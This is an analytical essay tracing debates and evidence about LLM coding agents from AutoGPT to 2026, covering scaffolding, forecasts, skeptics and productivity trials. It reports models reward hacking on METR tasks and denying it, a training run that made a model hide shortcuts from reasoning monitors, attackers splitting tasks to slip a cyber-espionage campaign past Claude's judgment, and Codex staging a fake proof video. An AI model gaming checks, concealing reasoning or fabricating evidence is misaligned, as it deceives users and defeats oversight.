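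Paul Christiano put rough numbers on the same question that summer. He then led the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he reasoned that companies were spending billions on larger models, and that if they spent only millions on agents, easy improvements would pile up for later. Work on agents now would use some of these up. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later on, and that a day of preparation later, with powerful systems available to study, was worth about two days now. If s is the number of days regained and v the value of each, the net effect is

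s × v − 1 = 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0.

Christiano considered any value of s from 0 to 0.9 reasonable, so the answer could fall anywhere from −1 to +0.8. This left him ambivalent, and he advised against speeding up agents as a safety strategy. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted the premise that scaffolding offers a fixed stock of improvements that people could use up, because it might bring a long series of them.

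The dispute resumed in 2025 with better evidence. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, argued that people consistently underestimated the overhang. He said that in three years programmers would know far better how to use the models of 2025, through prompts, fine-tuning and sampling as well as scaffolds. Evaluators who could not match that skill would make models look safer than they were. He cited Cursor and Claude Code as evidence, because he thought their strength came mainly from scaffolding.

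A commenter replied that Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of a SWE-bench test with only a shell, compared with 74% in a fuller set-up. The commenter added that METR had worked hard to improve its own agents, but had gained less than it would have by waiting six months for a lab to train a better model. Alfour answered that METR did not specialise in building coding agents. The later scaffold comparisons mostly support the commenter for software tasks and leading models, but they do not settle Alfour's wider point about everything people might learn to do with a fixed model. The commenter partly granted that wider point, and took the arrival of reasoning models as proof that there had been an overhang in training.

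That concession is largely consistent with *The Agency Overhang*, which had said that the danger did not depend on how the gap closed. There is less support for the concern it raised about a sudden jump, because agents took about two years and several generations of models to become useful for programming, and no scaffold is known to have made the original GPT-4 dangerous.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best real test so far. The attackers, who the company believes with high confidence were a Chinese state-sponsored group, built their own system around Claude Code, aimed it at about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The AI also made mistakes, such as inventing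 login details and presenting public information as secret.

This supports one part of the overhang argument, because outsiders added software to a released product and used it for harmful work that its maker had tried to prevent. But Anthropic also says that the attack depended on abilities that were absent or much weaker in models a year earlier, including programming and acting in long loops, so the attackers had not found an unnoticed ability in an old model. The episode is close to what Mowshowitz had hoped for, a limited attack that the company noticed, stopped and made public, but his argument also depends on people acting on the warning.

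Davidson and colleagues had already proposed a "safety buffer", a precaution that makes sense under either reading. Developers would apply protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous, to allow for improvements others may make to it later.

### Safety through readable steps

Herd's one piece of good news about AutoGPT was that it was far easier to understand than a neural network on its own, because its user gave it goals in English and could watch it reason about them in English. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023) developed a philosophical case for agents of this kind.

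Christiano argued in more detail that an agent like AutoGPT pursues its goal through single steps, each of which the model picks because a person would approve of it. Nobody has to write down a measurable target for the whole task, so the agent has no score to exploit. He thought such agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. Breaking a task into steps would also let an agent reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, and he considered weaker models less likely to deceive their trainers. An observer could inspect or change the work between steps.

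Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He knew of almost no tasks where splitting up the work beat a good prompt, and pointed out that AutoGPT did not work. He expected labs to get better agents by training them end to end in complicated environments, and expected the results to be hard to inspect. Another commenter offered the counterexample of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft using an elaborate scaffold and does much better than AutoGPT. Habryka accepted the example but guessed that OpenAI would use a lot of reinforcement learning and a much simpler scaffold if it wanted the same result.

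When Habryka pressed for something testable, Christiano gave several forecasts, and they came out differently.

Habryka was right about end-to-end training. Christiano guessed that it would make "at most marginal differences" to how well agents worked, probably smaller than the difference made by training on human ratings. The labs have since used it to build their reasoning models and coding agents, and Herd's review treats such training as what earlier agents lacked.

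The evidence on decomposition, or splitting a task among separate model calls, is less clear. Christiano gave a 50% chance that it would help about as much as letting a model reason step by step, provided that each call saw only its own part of the task. Claude Code's subagents work this way, but the main agent does most of its planning in a single loop, and published comparisons of coding scaffolds show no gain that large. Neither outcome would count strongly against a 50% forecast, but Habryka's doubts have held up better for programming.

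Christiano correctly predicted that models trained end to end would still reason in steps that people can follow, at least on the surface, break work into recognisable pieces, and use tools made for humans. Habryka's picture had made this look unlikely. Today's coding agents write out plans in words, keep to-do lists, and use the same command line and test programs as human programmers. Christiano also expected the gap between a model's instant answers and its answers after reasoning or using tools to keep growing, and the success of reasoning models shows he was right.

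Christiano's expectation about reward hacking proved wrong. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task's set-up. At the time, agents could not yet replace a programmer on long projects. Other experiments have found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the rate of such exploits. But Christiano was describing agents assembled from human-approved steps, and had said that his safety argument did not cover systems optimised end to end, as the agents that succeeded largely were.

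The spying campaign exposed a different weakness. Decomposing a task can make an agent easier for its overseer to follow, but it can also hide the task's purpose from the model. Christiano had argued that even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people would find unacceptable. The attackers got around such judgment by giving Claude small, innocent-looking tasks without the context that would have revealed what they were for.

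Habryka expected models' written reasoning to become less faithful as they learned to do more of the work internally. Mowshowitz agreed, though he thought a loss of readability could be a warning in itself. The evidence from 2025 is better than either expected. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) summarises tests in which models received clues to an answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. A model can use a simple clue without writing anything down, but complicated schemes are harder to carry out that way.

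Training can reduce this advantage. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a simplified explanation, suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point and mentioning a shortcut loses λ points. A model that takes a shortcut earns 1 − λ if it mentions the shortcut and 1 if it does not. An honest attempt earns q on average, where q is its chance of passing. The penalty makes shortcuts that the model mentions less attractive, but an unmentioned shortcut still earns more than honest work whenever q is below 1. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Habryka was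 therefore right that training can hide a model's reasoning, but it happened here because of a particular mistake, which developers can try to avoid.

After Habryka objected, Christiano edited his post to clarify that he was defending better scaffolds, not better end-to-end training, but he kept his forecasts. In a later review, Herd changed the safety argument itself. The 2023 post had stressed that language-model agents think in English, but the review named a different biggest advantage, which was that developers train the underlying models to follow instructions as intended. METR's findings are also a problem for this version, because the models that cheated on its tasks disavowed cheating when asked and showed that they knew users did not want it.

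## How skeptics and working programmers changed their assessments

Safety writers mostly assumed that agents would improve. Skeptics doubted it, and they made three claims of increasing strength. The mildest was that the agents of the time were too unreliable to use. A stronger claim was that no scaffold could fix this, because the problem was in the model. The strongest was that language models could never support real agents, regardless of scaffolding or training. People often moved between these claims without saying so, and some have held up much better than others.

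### Doubts about the first agents

In the discussion under *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, the commenter who took AutoGPT's failure as evidence against the whole approach made the first two claims and leaned towards the third. They thought that if a bare loop could not make GPT-4 competent, cleverer wrappers probably wouldn't either. Another participant, who had run Dungeons & Dragons games on ChatGPT, disagreed. They had found that summarising the old conversation made the games much better, and that having a second model prune the history made them smoother still.

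Memory management did help models with short context windows, but the commenter was right that a bare loop is a fair test of a model. Recent models pass that test on SWE-bench. It was a mistake to treat GPT-4's failure as strong evidence about its successors.

In *Thoughts on LLM Agents*, the programmer Fernando Borretti claimed only that nobody could download an agent, point it at a project, describe a change and come back an hour later to a finished pull request (a set of changes ready for review). Agents got stuck in loops or drifted off task. Some delayed the work by splitting a goal into subtasks, one of which was simply to do the work, and then splitting that subtask the same way.

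Borretti declined to pick a cause and listed five candidates:

- Some undiscovered law makes such agents impossible.
- The models are not good enough yet.
- The designs are too general, and programmers should aim at narrow uses.
- The designs are too simple and need many more parts.
- Models need training as parts of an agent, with the whole agent as one trainable system.

The second and fifth come closest to what happened. Models improved, and labs trained them on whole tasks with tools, although the tools remained ordinary, untrained software. The third is half right, because programming came first but with a very general loop. The fourth looks wrong for programming, where minimal scaffolds now nearly match elaborate ones.

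By 2025 some skeptics were making more general arguments. In *A Bear Case*, a LessWrong post from March of that year, Thane Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to artificial general intelligence. Useful agents are compatible with that prediction, so their later success does not refute it. Around the same time, a skeptic on the forum argued that if language models had learned any agency, some prompt would have brought it out by GPT-4, just as asking a model to think step by step had produced early signs of reasoning. The reply was that prompts had never produced long, effective reasoning either. Such reasoning required reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so failing to bring out an ability by prompting is weak evidence of what training could do. Coding agents became reliable after labs had spent months on such training, which supports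 the reply.

### Devin

The start-up Cognition announced Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". It reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of a 570-issue sample of SWE-bench without help, against 1.96% for the best earlier unaided system. The comparison was skewed in Devin's favor because the earlier system wrote its fix in a single pass and could not run tests or revise it. Devin's score is still believable, since SWE-agent, whose code was openly published, did almost as well two months later.

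One of Devin's launch videos showed it taking a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. In April the programmer behind the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs went through the video and found that the client had asked for instructions for running an existing image-recognition model on a cloud server, and that Devin never delivered them. Some of the bugs Devin fixed were in files it had written itself. The programmer did the job in a little over half an hour, while the timestamps in the video suggested that Devin had spent many hours.

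Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of the research company Answer.AI then used Devin for a month and published their results in January 2025. It succeeded at three of 20 tasks and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. It did well at copying data from Notion into a Google spreadsheet. When asked to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service did not support, it spent more than a day trying and invented features the service lacked. The testers could not find a pattern to predict which tasks would work.

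Three in 20 is 15%, close to the rate Cognition had reported, though the tasks were different and the sample was tiny. So the benchmark had given a reasonable idea of Devin's ability, unlike the label "software engineer". An agent that succeeds unpredictably, one time in seven, can take more time than it saves, because someone must check all seven attempts. At the end of 2024, Simon Willison's *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (2024) still listed agents among the things that had not really happened.

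### Three verdicts in 2025

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted on January 1, 2025 that agents would be hyped all year but remain "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". He also argued early that year that nobody could build reliable agents without first solving hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. In August, he judged his forecast correct in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025). He cited a bookkeeping test on a year of real accounts, in which errors compounded, and a Carnegie Mellon benchmark on which agents had failure rates of up to 70% on some tasks. He also pointed to reports that coding agents were filling projects with copied code that was hard to debug.

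In the same essay, Marcus expected agents to become some of the greatest time-savers in history, but "seriously" doubted that language models would ever be the right basis for them. He wanted neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, and he wanted it built around rich models of the world. He did not see how agents could work out without that.

METR supplied better evidence that summer with a randomized trial. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed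 it had cut it by 20%.

The trial tested experts on code they knew well, where it is hard for any assistant to help, so it did not show that AI slowed programmers in general. Its more durable result is that programmers' impressions of their own speed differed from the measurements. This counts against enthusiasts' reports and is a reason for caution about everything programmers said later.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. But 30 to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, which probably removed many of the tasks where it helped most. METR thought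 the true speed-up was likely larger and began redesigning the experiment, because developers' reluctance to work without AI had made the comparison unreliable.

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents were "cognitively lacking", could not learn continually or use computers well enough, and would need about a decade of work. Coacci (2025), reporting the interview for Fortune, noted that Karpathy already used Claude and Codex. Willison, who had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" a day earlier, saw that much of the disagreement was over the word "agent". Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern whom a company would hire. He claimed that agents fell well short of that standard, but his forecast of ten years' work implies that the problems can be solved.

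### The change that programmers date to November 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 models the same month. In January Willison (2026) called this an "inflection point" because a small improvement in the models had suddenly let them solve much harder coding problems. A jump like this makes sense if errors compound over long tasks.

Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, gives the most useful detail for judging what caused the change. Claude Code was already nine months old when Opus 4.5 came out, but Willison had not relied on it because it needed correcting too often. With Opus 4.5, its first result was generally right. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, likewise describes new models that made existing scaffolds dependable enough for daily use. *Link* (2026), a blogger's summary of his talk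 in May, quotes him attributing the change to the reinforcement learning that OpenAI and Anthropic had done for most of 2025. Anthropic had also been updating Claude Code, so his before-and-after comparison does not isolate the effect of the model. However, *My personal tipping point* (2026) describes a week in January when a programmer wrote most of their code with agents. The programmer used Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and the independent OpenCode, which also suggests that the model contributed.

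In *November Inflection*, Martin Fowler (2026), a well-known writer on software design, gave more credit to the pairing of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. He quoted the programmer Adam Tornhill, who had written code by hand for almost four decades and stopped in late 2025. Fowler also noted that the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models. The timing of the shift therefore reflects both when the agents improved and when many programmers discovered the improvement.

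Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work and technology, surveyed more than 300 developers that winter. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, he recalls that most had shifted from writing code to instructing agents. The survey is decent evidence of how the respondents worked, but METR's first trial is a reason not to treat it as evidence of how much time they saved.

In November, Karpathy did about 80% of his coding by hand and 20% with agents, and in December the proportions were reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). In a post that Willison (2026) reprinted in February, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited the models' higher quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity. Anthropic hired him later, in May, according to Axios'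 *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

Karpathy stopped calling agents unreliable for programming, but he still had reservations about their code, which The Decoder (2026) lists as subtle conceptual errors, unchecked assumptions and overcomplicated solutions. He did not use these posts to withdraw the October forecast about agents that could do an employee's whole job.

In late February, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for weeks. Knuth wrote in a note, quoted by Willison, that he would have to revise his opinions of generative AI "one of these days".

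### Marcus on Claude Code

After the source code of Claude Code leaked in spring 2026, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code deserved that description because of its scaffold. He pointed to a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, a large set of if-then rules of the kind AI researchers wrote decades ago, and concluded that Claude Code was better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. In a post on X, reprinted by traeai, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code and denied that Claude Code was a victory for pure language models.

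He is right that Claude Code is more than a language model and that it needs its loop and tools. The CORE-Bench result also shows that a scaffold can sometimes make a very large difference. But his argument is a weak explanation of why agents started to work. AutoGPT was neurosymbolic in the same sense, with thousands of lines of ordinary code around GPT-4, and it failed. Claude Code already had its rules and tools when Willison still found it unreliable, before November 2025. And if half a million lines of symbolic code were the main cause, replacing them with a minimal scaffold should greatly reduce performance, but it barely lowers Opus 5.5's score on SWE-bench Verified.

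Marcus presents Claude Code as a vindication, but his position has narrowed. In 2025 he could not see how agents would work without rich world models as a central component. In 2026 he treats the combination of a language model with ordinary software as a first step that has already succeeded, and world models as something still needed for trustworthy AI. His view of the surrounding software has changed even more. When Newport was looking back on 2025, Marcus had dismissed agents as "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools", a remark that appears in Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*

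### Code quality, supervision and work beyond code

One of the converts in Newport's account has since changed his mind again. In January 2026 this senior engineer guessed that Claude Code had cut a week's task to two days. Months later he told Newport that features he had generated with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. The code looked reasonable and its bugs were hard to spot, and reviewing code written by someone or something else is difficult and easy to skip. He went back to writing most of his code by hand.

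A reader who replied to Newport had the opposite problem. The programmer fixed a difficult bug with Claude Fable, spent days checking the change and got it through a strict review, but then could barely explain it to a manager. Better models would not obviously help, because the agent's work was correct and the programmer lacked the understanding that comes from doing the work oneself. Other readers reported months of trouble-free use, mostly on new projects, but one who worked on complicated reinsurance software had to redo most of the tasks given to Claude Code.

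Dan Luu's *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* describes a worse failure from mid-2025. When asked to prove which change had introduced a bug, Codex produced a convincing before-and-after video that it had staged in an artificial browser environment. Luu still uses agents heavily, and thinks that very thorough automated testing can produce better software than human review. In remarks that Willison quoted in September 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic, the creator of Claude Code, also emphasized automated checks. He wanted production code written by Claude to meet a higher bar than human code, enforced by tests, automated reviews and daily searches for crashes. He warned of a hard-to-maintain "mess" without these checks. Since the creator of Claude Code shares the concern about quality, it is unlikely to be a misunderstanding by people who have not tried the tool.

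Results from the second half of 2026 weaken the objection without removing it. By November, Willison found that the newest Claude model could build any software he could clearly describe, and he had published a series of releases of his own projects in three weeks. But in Arjmandi's tests on private tasks, revised in September, leading agents solved only about half. Programmers with clear goals and good tests can easily discard the failures, but on an old, tangled system with few tests, a failure may reach customers before anyone catches it.

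Adoption is also uneven. Van Eyck (2026), in *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026*, summarises industry reports that agents open more pull requests than humans at the most advanced companies, while the median company pays twelve dollars for an AI seat.

At the end of 2025, there was a strong case that agents' success with code would not carry over to other work. Newport observed that no other kind of work had an equivalent of Claude Code, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. In mid-2026 he still held that almost every recent breakthrough concerned code or mathematics. There are now counterexamples, though many of them turn another task into programming. Willison gave Claude access to five microphones, and it located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. Told that a strategy game was not fun enough,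 Opus 5.5 spent 12 hours play-testing and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining. In *Nobody here writes code by hand any more*, Grigory Sapunov (2026), who runs an AI translation company, reports that AI has also changed how he does research and deals with accountants and paperwork. These are individual accounts, one of them from someone who sells AI, and they are weaker than the evidence for programming, but they make it hard to maintain that agents are useful only for writing software.

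Marcus still says agents are unreliable, but his concern has changed. In 2025, he complained that they could not be trusted with a calendar because they would get it wrong. In October 2026, after press reports of incidents caused by agents at Anthropic, he compared them to cars with defective brakes in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026). He now wants governments to withdraw them because of the damage they could do.
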